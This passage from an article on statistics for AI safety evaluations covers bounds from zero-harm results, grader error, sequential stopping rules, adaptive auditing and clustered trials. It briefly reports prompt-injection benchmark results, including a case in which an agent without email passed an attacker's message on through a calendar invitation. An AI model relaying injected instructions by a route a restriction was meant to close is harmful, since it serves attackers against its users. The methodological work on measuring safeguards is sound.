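(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, so θ ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To get the bound below 1%, a team needs about 300 trials without a single harmful response, and to get below 0.1% it needs about 3,000.

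A bound doesn't tell the team how far the result should change its beliefs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this by comparing two hypotheses, an elevated harm rate p and an acceptable rate half as high. The prior odds are the probability of the elevated rate divided by the probability of the acceptable one. After n harmless responses, the team multiplies those odds by

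[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests. If the elevated rate is 1%, passing all 520 prompts divides the odds of that rate by about 14, so a starting probability of 50% falls to 7%. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, passing divides the odds by only 1.3, and the probability falls from 50% to about 43%. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would still pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

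Kaur calls the largest shift that a result can produce within a fixed testing budget its evidential ceiling. The number of harmless responses needed for a given shift grows in proportion as the harm gets rarer:

| Elevated harm rate | To halve the odds | To divide them by 10 | To divide them by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

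The last column applies to someone who starts at even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. An arm with no harmful outcomes in 40 trials falls far short of all these figures, and would lower the odds of a 1% harm rate by less than a fifth.

Comparing two models takes even more data. Kaur estimates that a test needs nearly 3,700 prompts per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

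The calculation assumes that trials are approximately independent and that the rule for scoring harm is fixed. It limits harm in real use only if the prompts there resemble those in the test. The choice of an acceptable rate half as high has a limited effect. At 0.1%, even a comparison with a model that never does harm raises the shift only from 1.3 to 1.7.

One of Kaur's headline claims is that, with a 1% elevated rate, a result with no harmful responses carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a result with one. Both results favour the lower rate, since a 1% rate would produce about five harmful responses in 520. A single harmful response favours the elevated rate only when that rate is below about 0.27%.

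A failed attack by skilled attackers can be stronger evidence that a model is acceptable than a pass on a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a failure divides those odds by only 1.5. Estimating these rates requires trying the campaign on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable, and Kaur says that laboratories rarely report the results of such checks. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a commercial security-testing company that stands to benefit from a conclusion favouring skilled attacks over bigger benchmarks, though readers can easily check the arithmetic themselves.

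### Severity behind a yes-or-no label

All these methods count every harmful response equally, whether the model insulted a user or sent customer records to a stranger. If the pilot's eight harmful responses without the safeguard were mild and the two with it were serious, the fall from 20% to 5% would be no reason to adopt the safeguard.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades the actions of AI agents on a seven-level severity scale, based on whether an action was reversible, affected other people or gave someone new access. One defence marked untrusted text so that the agent would not treat it as instructions. On GPT-4o mini, it lowered the share of successful attacks from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs at the two most severe levels rose from one to three. With about 50 runs in each condition, either change could easily be due to chance. The example shows how a lower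 attack-success rate could hide an increase in severe actions, but it's weak evidence that this defence causes one.

A second defence removed some of the agent's tools and lowered the recorded attack success rate from 40% to zero. In one run, the agent could no longer send email but passed on the attacker's message in a calendar invitation, which was not counted because the benchmark checked only for an email. A bound calculated from zero recorded events doesn't account for harm that the scoring rule can't detect.

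Measuring severity can also reveal benefits that a binary label understates. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained models to give as much help as is safe, instead of either complying or refusing. In a controlled comparison, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% for a refusal-trained model. That is a modest gain, but the share of clearly unsafe responses was a third lower. The paper also compares two released models on biological risk. Among their unsafe answers, 42.7% of o3's carried moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. These models differ in much more than their safety training, so the controlled comparison is better evidence about the intervention.

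A team can count severe harms separately, but these are rarer, so 40 trials per arm are usually too few to draw firm conclusions about them. An average severity score uses all the data, but it requires deciding how many mild harms equal one severe harm.

### Thresholds chosen after seeing the data

Many graders return a score, so the team has to choose which scores count as harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reproduces the instructions for several AI graders. In one case, the grader must rate harmfulness from 1 to 5, to one decimal place, with no definitions for the levels in between. Human ratings need a cutoff too. Yuan and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 3 and counted a 2, "borderline safe", as safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counts 3 or more on a five-point scale as harmful, which includes partial answers with heavy caveats.

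Any of these cuts may be reasonable if the team chooses it in advance. Suppose the pilot's counts of eight and two come from a cut at 3, and a cut at 4 would have left four and one. Fisher's test would then give a p-value of 0.36 instead of 0.087. A five-point scale allows four cuts, so a team that tries them all and reports the best has up to four chances of a false positive. If each test has a 5% false positive rate, the overall rate is between 5% and 20%, staying below 20% because the four tests use the same responses and tend to agree. The team can report the other cuts as a check if it has already said which one it would base its conclusion on.

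### Grader error

Even with a fixed threshold, the grader will mislabel some responses. Its sensitivity is the share of truly harmful responses that it labels harmful, and its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmless. If the true harm rate is θ, then on average

observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

If a grader has 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity, a true harm rate of 20% without the safeguard appears as 20.4%, because missed harms and false alarms nearly cancel. A true rate of 5% with the safeguard appears as 7.35%, because most responses are harmless and false alarms on them outnumber missed harms. The measured effect is therefore about 13 percentage points, compared with a true effect of 15.

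If the grader has the same error rates in both arms, the false alarms cancel in the difference, leaving

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

The factor in brackets, known as Youden's J, is 0.87 here. Dividing the observed difference by J recovers 15 points. For a single rate, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978:

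true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1/J², which is 1.32 here. False alarms also add noise to the raw counts. Together, these make the variance of the pilot's estimated effect about 47% higher than with perfect labels, as if each arm had 27 trials instead of 40. The correction restores the size of the effect but doesn't make it more significant, because it divides both the estimate and its standard error by J.

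A team also has to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity by comparing it with human labels. If people label 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses for this purpose, the uncertainty in the two error rates adds nearly a third to the variance of the safeguard arm's corrected harm rate, according to the variance formula of Lee and colleagues. It adds only about 1% to the variance of the difference between arms, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both.

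Shrinkage from grader error can lead a team to wrongly rule out a side effect. Teams sometimes treat this error as harmless caution because it also makes it harder to show that a safeguard works. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a study of AI-designed drugs, points out that a test for showing that a difference is below some limit becomes too lenient if it ignores misclassification. With J at 0.87, a 5.7-point rise in over-refusal would look like a 5-point rise.

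### How accurate real graders are

The example's figures are realistic for a good grader on an easy task. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports 87% sensitivity and 97% specificity for GPT-5.4 when it judged whether two peer-review comments were similar. Sensitivity varies far more among graders of harm, ranging from 6% to 97% across the four that *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared with human labels on 596 responses.

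Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a grader when harm is rare. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), a grader made 5,000 decisions, 146 of them on items that people considered harmful. It was right about 94% of the time, yet it missed 76 of the 146 harmful items and raised 233 false alarms. Its J (the share of harmful items it caught minus the share of harmless items it flagged) was about 0.43, so a true 15-point reduction in the harm rate would have appeared as a reduction of 6 or 7 points.

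Poor sensitivity also undermines the rule of three. If a grader raises no false alarms but catches only one harm in five, and it records none in 40 trials, the upper bound on the harm rate is 36%, not 7%. A team that doesn't know its grader's sensitivity can't calculate this bound, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues about graders of customer-service agents.

### When grader error differs between the arms

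The correction for a difference assumes that the grader's error rates are the same in both arms, but a safeguard can easily violate this by changing how the model writes. Suppose a safeguard leaves the true harm rate at 20% but makes the model add disclaimers to its harmful answers. If the grader's sensitivity falls from 90% to 40% on those answers, the observed harm rate drops from 20.4% to 10.4%, and the safeguard appears to reduce harm by 10 percentage points when it has no effect.

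Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this in a test of accuracy on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that assumed the grader had the same error rates on both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval well away from zero.

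*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that safety graders also do better on some models and attacks than on others. Across the settings it tested, their average accuracy was only slightly better than chance. However, people labelled only responses that another automated grader had flagged as harmful, so the sample left out the easy refusals that make up much of an ordinary test.

A team should therefore estimate the grader's errors separately in each arm, using human labels from people who don't know which arm a response came from. In *SARSteer* (2025), a test of a defence for audio models, annotators labelled responses without seeing the model, the defence or the AI grader's label. By their labels, the grader missed 3 of 186 harmful responses and flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. Asking one AI grader the same question several times can't replace human labels, because its repeated answers tend to contain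 the same mistakes. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) found that on one benchmark, ten ratings from the same model gave less information than two independent ratings.

In a pilot with 80 responses, people can label every response. This avoids the AI grader's errors and takes less work than building a separate calibration set of 100 examples. Human reviewers also make mistakes, so two of them should label each response independently and settle any disagreements before they learn which arm the response came from.

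## Checking results repeatedly and stopping early

An ordinary p-value is calculated as if the team fixed the number of trials in advance and tested once. In the pilot with 80 scenarios, the team checks the results after 10, 20 and 40 trials per arm. If it plans to adopt the safeguard the first time the p-value is below 0.05, a useless safeguard has three chances to pass. For normally distributed outcomes, testing at those three points raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 11%.

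### How fast the error grows

The statisticians Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe worked out the effect of repeated testing in 1969. The figures below are for evenly spaced looks when there is no real effect. Most come from *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* (Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud, 2017). The figure for ten looks comes from *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025), and the figure for 1,000 looks comes from the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*.

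| Looks at the data | Chance that at least one p-value is below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | nearly 20% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The false positive rate grows slowly because each check reuses most of the data from the one before, but it never levels off. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that a team willing to collect unlimited data will eventually see a p-value below any fixed threshold, even if the effect is zero.

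The problem is somewhat milder for short runs of yes-or-no outcomes, because a handful of events can rarely be extreme enough to reject the null hypothesis. *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (Statistics in Seattle, 2014) simulated testing a rate against 50% after every observation. The false positive rate was about 6% with up to 10 observations, 16% with up to 40 and 26% with up to 150.

Extending a pilot after its result narrowly misses significance has the same effect. A team that gets a p-value of 0.06, runs 20 more trials and tests again has checked its results twice, even if it didn't plan to.

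### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

In 1945 Abraham Wald published a test designed to be checked after every observation. Manufacturers used it for quality control during the Second World War. It compares two specific hypotheses using a likelihood ratio, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other.

Suppose the team knows that the model responds harmfully 20% of the time without the safeguard, and hopes the safeguard lowers this to 5%. The likelihood ratio starts at 1. Each harmless response in the safeguard arm multiplies it by 0.95/0.80, or 1.19, and each harmful one by 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. The ratio is about 5.6 after 10 harmless responses, 6.5 after 20 trials with one harmful response, and 43 after 40 trials with two.

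Let α be the acceptable chance of adopting a useless safeguard and β the acceptable chance of missing one that works. Wald's test stops at either of two thresholds:

adopt if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α

drop if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α)

With α at 5% and β at 20%, the thresholds are 16 and 0.21. The upper threshold works because any sequence of outcomes that reaches it is at least 16 times as probable at a 5% harm rate as at a 20% rate. If such sequences have a total probability of 80% at the lower rate, their total probability at the higher rate is at most 5%.

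The team would adopt the safeguard after 17 harmless responses in a row, and each harmful response would raise the number of harmless ones needed by about eight. In the pilot, testing after every response would have ended the trial at response 17, 26 or 35, depending on when the two harmful responses came. If the first two responses had been harmful, the ratio would have fallen to 0.06 and the team would have dropped the safeguard instead.

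The ratio moves in jumps, so the actual error rates differ slightly from the planned ones. Here the test leads to adopting a useless safeguard 4.8% of the time and missing one that works 12% of the time. A test with a fixed number of trials needs 37 to achieve about the same error rates. Wald's test needs 25 on average if the safeguard works and 13 if it does nothing.

The test has no maximum length, and Wetterslev and colleagues suggest this is one reason medical researchers rarely use it. If the true rate lies between the two hypotheses, the ratio may drift for a long time before reaching either threshold. It does eventually reach one, but researchers can't say in advance when, which makes the test hard to budget for.

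A bigger problem for the pilot is that the team doesn't know the baseline. The 20% observed in the control arm is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 35%. If the true baseline were 10%, the same 2 harmful responses in 40 would give a ratio of only about 2 in favour of the safeguard. A team using a test built for a 20% baseline would then adopt a useless safeguard about half the time, because the model would look much safer than expected even without an effective safeguard. Relying on a known baseline also gives up the protection of a control arm run at the same time on the same version of the model.

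### Planned looks with stricter thresholds

Group sequential designs compare both arms at a few planned looks and use stricter thresholds to keep the overall false positive rate at 5%. Stuart Pocock proposed using the same threshold at every look. *Sequential Analysis* gives a p-value threshold of 0.0221 for three evenly spaced looks. Gluud and Thorlund give a threshold of 0.0107 for ten looks.

Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed thresholds that are very strict at first and relax later. If t is the share of the planned data collected, the team stops when the difference exceeds c/√t standard errors, where c is a constant chosen to keep the overall false positive rate at 5%. The table shows both designs applied to the pilot's unevenly spaced looks, using the z-test.

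| Trials per arm | Pilot's p-value | Pocock threshold | O'Brien-Fleming threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.060 | 0.021 | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.005 |
| 40 | 0.043 | 0.021 | 0.048 |

The pilot fails under Pocock's design and narrowly passes under O'Brien and Fleming's. With Fisher's exact test, the final p-value is 0.087 and the pilot fails under both. A team that chose between the designs after seeing the results would lose the protection they offer against false positives. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a reporting guideline for medical trials, says the protocol should specify the method.

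Both designs need extra trials if the study runs to the end. To keep 80% power (the chance of detecting a real effect of the planned size) with three evenly spaced looks, Pocock's design raises the maximum sample by about 17% and O'Brien and Fleming's by about 2%. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found increases of 0.4% to 3.8% for O'Brien-Fleming boundaries with one interim look. Pocock's design needs a larger increase because it gives a better chance of stopping early. O'Brien and Fleming's is usually the better choice for a small pilot, since ten trials per arm are seldom enough to justify adopting an intervention.

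### Stopping when success has become unlikely

A team may also want to stop because the safeguard looks likely to fail. Hagar, Golchi and Klein (2025), in *Group Sequential Design with Posterior and Posterior Predictive Probabilities*, describe a Bayesian way to judge this. The team repeatedly draws a pair of harm rates from the current posterior, simulates the remaining trials at those rates, and checks whether the completed study would meet the success criterion. The share of simulations that meet it is the predictive probability of success.

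Suppose the pilot succeeds if, starting from uniform priors, the final probability that the safeguard reduces harm is at least 0.975. If there are five harmful responses without the safeguard and one with it after 20 trials per arm, the predictive probability of success is about 67%, so it would be reasonable to continue. If there were instead three harmful responses in each arm, the predictive probability would be about 2%, and the remaining 40 trials would almost certainly be wasted.

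The predictive probability differs from the posterior probability that the safeguard works, which was already 0.95 at the second look, because it also depends on how many trials remain. A promising safeguard can have a low predictive probability when the pilot is nearly over. In that case, a longer study may make more sense than dropping the safeguard.

Stopping for futility can't increase the false positive rate, since it only removes chances to succeed. It does lower power, because some effective safeguards do poorly in early trials and get dropped. The A/B testing study found that an unadjusted futility rule left power well below the 80% target, so a team should simulate its rule beforehand and add trials to compensate.

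### E-processes

Group sequential designs control the false positive rate only for checks planned in advance. An e-process allows any number of checks, at any time and for any reason. It can be understood as the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that the safeguard does nothing. The betting rules ensure that, if the hypothesis is true, the gambler's expected wealth is at most one unit under any betting strategy and stopping rule.

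Ville's inequality then limits how often the gambler gets rich by luck:

Pr(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

A gambler who stops on reaching 20 units has at most a 5% chance of getting there, because a higher chance would put the expected wealth above 1, which the rules exclude. So a team that declares success only when the e-process reaches 20 has a false positive rate of at most 5%, however often it checks the results.

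Wald's ratio is an e-process when the baseline is known. If the harm rate is really 20%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.1875 + 0.2 × 0.25, which is exactly 1. But with an unknown baseline, the bets have to be fair whatever rate the two arms share. One solution is to take the trials in pairs, one from each arm, and multiply by

Pr(pair's outcomes if the rates are 20% and 5%) / Pr(pair's outcomes if both are 12.5%)

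If only the response without the safeguard is harmful, the pair multiplies the wealth by 1.74, and if only the response with the safeguard is harmful, the pair multiplies it by 0.37. Two harmless responses leave the wealth almost unchanged. Whenever both arms have the same harm rate, the average multiplier is at most 1.

| Trials per arm | E-process, baseline known to be 20% | E-process, baseline unknown |
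|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| 40 | 43 | 8.9 |

With an unknown baseline, the e-process ends the pilot well short of 20, even when the bets use the rates the pilot later observed, which no team could have known in advance. If those rates continued, it would reach 20 after about 55 trials per arm. The team could keep running trials until then, which a group sequential design wouldn't allow after the final look. The calculation assumes independent trials; an e-process remains valid under dependence only if each bet stays fair given the outcomes so far.

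### What unlimited looks cost

In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated a study of a reading app with up to 1,000 pupils per group, checking the results after every 10. Stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 gave false positives in 37.6% of studies. With an e-process, the false positive rate was 2.2%, well below the 5% limit, partly because Ville's inequality also covers checks that the study would never make.

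That caution reduces power. When the app raised scores by 0.2 standard deviations, the e-process had detected the effect in 21% of studies by the time they reached 200 pupils per group, compared with 52% for a fixed test of that size. By 1,000 pupils per group, the e-process had detected it in 92%.

Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, report a larger gap. In one example, an e-process had 44% power where a fixed test had 90%, and they say that an e-process often needs nearly twice the sample to match a fixed test. At each look, their alternative calculates the probability that the final test will reject the null hypothesis, assuming no effect in the remaining data, and stops if that probability is high enough. They use simulation to set the stopping threshold so that the overall false positive rate is 5%.

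In their example, this kept 91% power and required at most about 2% more trials. When they replayed the data from a stroke trial of 19,397 patients, they reached the final conclusion at 7 months instead of 15. The method needs a fixed maximum sample size, but that matters little for a pilot with a firm budget. An e-process makes more sense when nobody knows how long testing will continue.

### Confidence sequences

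A confidence sequence is an interval that a team can recalculate after every trial, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) build one in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* by running a separate e-process against every candidate rate and keeping the candidates whose e-process has stayed below 20.

For the safeguard arm, with 2 harmful responses in 40 trials, a confidence sequence that spreads its bets evenly over all possible rates gives an interval from 0.1% to 24%. The Wilson interval, which is valid for a single look, runs from 1.4% to 16.5%. The confidence sequence doesn't exclude a harm rate of 20%, but Wald's ratio of 43 is strong evidence against that rate. The results differ because Wald's test bets only on a rate of 5%. A team can get a stronger result by concentrating its bets on the rate it expects,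 but the result will be weaker if that prediction is wrong.

Hsu and Shekhar also tried to narrow the interval faster by choosing questions based on how earlier models had answered them, but on some datasets choosing at random worked better. If the selection rule almost never picks certain questions, the method has to bet cautiously. The rule also relies on predictions of the new model's answers, which may be wrong.

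### Whether Bayesians can ignore the stopping rule

Suppose one team planned 40 trials per arm from the start, while another planned to stop as soon as the results looked good and happened to stop at 40. If both teams got 8 harmful responses in one arm and 2 in the other, their p-values should differ because the second team had more chances of a false positive, but their posteriors are the same. Bayes' theorem uses only the probability of the observed outcomes, and the decision to stop adds no information about the safeguard beyond those outcomes.

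Many Bayesians consider it a strength that the posterior does not depend on the stopping rule. It seems odd that the evidence about a safeguard should change with what the team would have done with results it never saw. Also, if safeguards' true effects follow the prior, the safeguard helps in 97.5% of the pilots that stop when the posterior probability of benefit is exactly 97.5%, whatever the stopping rule.

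The opposing argument is that this guarantee depends on how accurate the prior is. A flat prior gives zero probability to an effect of exactly zero, yet teams probably test many safeguards that do almost nothing. For such a safeguard, a 97.5% posterior probability of benefit is about as easy to reach as a one-sided p-value of 0.025. Nearly one in five useless safeguards would reach that threshold within 100 looks at the data, and all of them would with unlimited looks. Patra and Jha cite work showing that Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data, can also fail to control false positives under some popular default priors.

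A Bayesian can reply that the problem comes from the flat prior. The sceptical prior from earlier, with 95% confidence that the safeguard changes the harm rate by less than 10 points, makes early stopping harder. To reach a 97.5% probability of benefit, the observed reduction must be about 6.0 standard errors at the first look, 4.5 at the second and 3.4 at the third. These thresholds are stricter than O'Brien and Fleming's. But the prior's influence weakens as data accumulate, so even this prior gives no guarantee over unlimited looks.

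The Bayesian argument is right about what a team should believe after a given set of results, as long as the prior reflects what the team believed beforehand. But the team can't use it to work out how often its procedure would approve useless safeguards. To estimate this rate, the team can simulate many pilots of a safeguard that has no effect and apply its own prior and stopping rule to each. Hagar and colleagues use simulations to choose Bayesian thresholds and sample sizes that keep both false positives and false negatives within set limits.

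### Why the winners look better than they are

Early stopping also exaggerates the size of the effect. A study stops early because its results so far are unusually good, and part of that is usually luck. With ten trials per arm, the smallest significant difference under the z-test is four harmful responses against none, or 40 points. So if the true reduction is 15 points and the pilot stops for success at the first look, the team will report a reduction of at least 40. A valid stopping boundary makes this happen less often, but it requires an even larger difference, so the exaggeration is worse when it does happen.

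Choosing the best of several interventions has a similar effect, known as the winner's curse. Suppose a team tests five safeguards in separate pilots. Each safeguard truly lowers harm by 5 points, and the standard error of each pilot is 7.2 points, as in the example. The largest measured reduction among the five will be about 13 points on average. With ten safeguards, it would be about 16.

The bias also appears in medicine. Patra and Jha describe an estimate, based on 23,551 randomised trials, that effects with commonly reported significant p-values were exaggerated on average and that their nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect only about 90% of the time.

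Acting on an early result can also stop people from collecting the data that would correct it. Wetterslev and colleagues describe four small trials of cooling patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. Together, the trials suggested that cooling lowered mortality by 17% (p = 0.05), but they included less than half the patients needed to establish such an effect. For the next ten years, international guidelines recommended cooling, and nobody ran another randomised trial comparing it with no cooling. A larger trial then found no benefit from cooling to 33°C, and when its results were included, the combined evidence was no longer statistically significant. Its control patients were held at 36°C, so it didn't exactly repeat the earlier comparison.

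The simplest remedy is to test the winning safeguard again on fresh scenarios and use only the new results to estimate its effect. If that requires too many resources, the team can shrink the estimate with a prior based on earlier safeguards, which corrects for selection to the extent that the prior is accurate.

### Comparing robot policies in a few dozen trials

Robotics researchers face much the same constraints as safety evaluators, because someone has to reset the scene by hand after every attempt. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential test for comparing how often two robot policies (programs that control a robot's movements) complete a task. The evaluator first sets a maximum number of trials and a false positive rate. Before testing begins, a computer works out which combinations of successes and failures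 would justify stopping after each trial, spreading the allowed false positive rate evenly across the planned trials.

The researchers compared the method with others, including an e-process that bets on pairs of trials. They used a false positive rate of 5% for the physical robots and 1% for the simulated ones.

| Task | Success rates | Trials run per policy | Trials needed by the new test | Trials needed by the e-process |
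|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel | 56% and 92% | 50 | 21 | 20 |
| Cleaning up a spill | 40% and 82% | 50 | 14 | 13 |
| Carrot on a plate, with more or fewer distracting objects | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision | No decision |
| Carrot on a plate, two models | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision | No decision |
| Eggplant in a basket (simulated) | 40% and 56% | 500 | 119 | 192 |
| Stacking cubes (simulated) | 0% and 3% | 500 | 199 | 329 |

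The spill task compared one policy under familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The figures for the towel and spill tasks are based on a maximum of 200 trials. Raising that maximum to 500 increased the new test's stopping times only to 23 trials for the towel task and 18 for the spill task.

Either method can detect differences of around 40 points in a couple of dozen trials, and the e-process needs no more trials than the new test. Smaller differences need far more trials. Snyder and colleagues estimate that the evaluator would have to allow up to 500 trials per policy to settle the two carrot comparisons. Stacking cubes is the closest match to a rare harm, and there the new test needed about 40% fewer trials than the e-process, but still almost 200 per policy.

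Each stopping time comes from replaying one set of results, so the exact figures partly reflect luck. The towel trials also repeated five starting positions ten times each, so the trials are less independent than the test assumes.

### Savings on a large benchmark

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's method to stored results from 206 models that answer questions about images and text. Stopping once a model's score was known to within 2.5 points let testers skip 80% of the examples. For pairs from the top 50 models, early stopping usually skipped at least 60% of the examples if the true gap was larger than 2 points. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark, and about a quarter of all pairs remained undecided even after all the examples were used.

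The benchmark had about 14,400 examples, so an 80% cut still leaves nearly 2,900. A pilot with 40 trials per arm has no such surplus. In a small pilot, sequential testing is mainly useful because it lets the team stop if the effect is very large, or add trials if it isn't, without invalidating the result.

### Auditing with cases chosen along the way

Besides choosing when to stop, red teamers usually choose each new case based on the model's earlier responses, concentrating on whatever seems to make it fail. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, show that this kind of search can support a valid conclusion, provided the conclusion is about whether a weakness exists.

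They test the hypothesis that the system meets a performance threshold in every group that makes up at least 5% of cases. Before each response, the auditor picks a suspect group and bets that the system will do badly on a case drawn from it. If the hypothesis is true, the auditor can't expect to profit from betting on any group, so Ville's inequality holds however the auditor chooses the groups.

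Suppose the threshold is 83% accuracy and the auditor bets on 63%. Each error multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.37/0.17, or about 2.2, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.63/0.83, or about 0.76. In a group with 58% accuracy, the wealth would typically reach 20 after about 18 responses.

Zhou and colleagues tested their method on an AI system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. People had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the human labels 88% of the time overall, above the 83% threshold, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. An automated auditor that wasn't given the categories learned to concentrate on the weak ones, and it detected a weakness more often than auditors with fixed sampling plans. In a separate experiment with simulated failures, an auditor that was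 given the weak group in advance needed only 15 to 25 responses to detect the failures.

Passing an audit is harder to interpret. The framework can also reject the hypothesis that the auditor will find a weakness, but only after a search budget set in advance has run out, and the result applies only to that auditor's search. In the simulated experiment, auditors with fixed plans were bad at finding weaknesses, so they often passed systems that had them.

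An adaptive audit can't estimate a system's average harm rate or a safeguard's average effect. The auditor looks for failures, so the share of harmful responses reflects the auditor's skill as well as the system's behaviour. Auditing the system with and without a safeguard doesn't solve this, because the auditor will test different cases each time. Nor does testing more cases, as the search may become even more concentrated.

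An evaluator can recover the average for real use by drawing cases at random with known probabilities, even if those probabilities change as results arrive. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) weights each result by its group's share of the target population divided by the group's probability of selection. Suppose payment requests are 10% of real use but half of the test cases, and the model responds harmfully to 30% of them and to 2% of everything else. The raw harm rate in the test is 16%. Weighting payment requests by 0.2 and other requests by 1.8 gives 4.8%, the correct average for real use. A red teamer who follows hunches has no such probabilities to record, so a team that wants both to find weaknesses and to estimate the average effect should set aside some randomly chosen cases for the estimate.

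## When trials are not independent

The tests and intervals so far treat the 40 trials in each arm of the pilot as independent, but each arm has only eight templates, with five versions of each. A cluster is a group of trials that tend to share an outcome.

Versions of one template form a cluster, and so do repeated samples of one prompt. Clusters leave the estimated effect right on average but make it look more precise than it is. It is worse if one trial changes another, because the estimate itself may then be wrong. Trials can affect each other if agents share memory or tools, if they communicate, or if a tester learns from earlier results.

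### The design effect

Write σ² for the variance of one outcome and r for the correlation between two outcomes in the same cluster, and suppose that different clusters are independent. The total for a cluster of m trials has variance mσ² from the trials themselves, plus rσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of trials:

variance of a cluster's total = mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)r]

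An arm of n trials contains n/m clusters. Adding up their variances and dividing by n² gives

variance of the arm's average = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

If the trials were independent, the variance of the mean would be σ²/n, so clustering multiplies it by 1 + (m − 1)r, which is called the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would produce the same variance.

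The pilot has clusters of five, so if r is 0.3, the design effect is 2.2 and the 40 trials in each arm are equivalent to about 18 independent trials. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.2, or 1.48, so the z-statistic falls from 2.03 to 1.37 and the p-value rises from 0.043 to 0.17. The 95% interval for the reduction in harm widens from between 1 and 29 percentage points to between −6 and 36. Dividing the counts by 2.2 before updating the uniform priors lowers the probability of any reduction from 0.976 to about 0.89.

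A correlation of 0.3 is not extreme. At an average harm rate of 20%, it means a second version of a template has a 44% chance of producing harm if the first version did, and a 14% chance if it didn't. Much smaller correlations matter when clusters are large. With 100 samples of each prompt, a correlation of 0.05 multiplies the variance by almost six.

### One prompt or a population of prompts

Whether repeated samples of a prompt count as independent depends on the claim they are used to support. If the model is fixed and every conversation starts afresh, the samples are independent evidence about that prompt's harm rate. But they are correlated as evidence about prompts in general, because they all share that prompt's difficulty.

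The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has separate names for the two targets. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the questions in a test and "generalized accuracy" for performance on the wider population of similar questions. The difference is easy to see in the variance. With n prompts and s samples of each, the variance of the average is

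σ²r/n + σ²(1 − r)/(ns)

The term σ²r/n comes from the choice of prompts, and the other term comes from randomness in the model's responses. Together they equal the earlier formula with clusters of size s. Extra samples per prompt can shrink the second term towards zero, but they don't change the first. Only the second term matters for a claim about the tested prompts, while both matter for a claim about similar prompts.

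NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A decision to adopt a safeguard nearly always depends on prompts the team hasn't tested, so it needs the wider interval for generalized accuracy.

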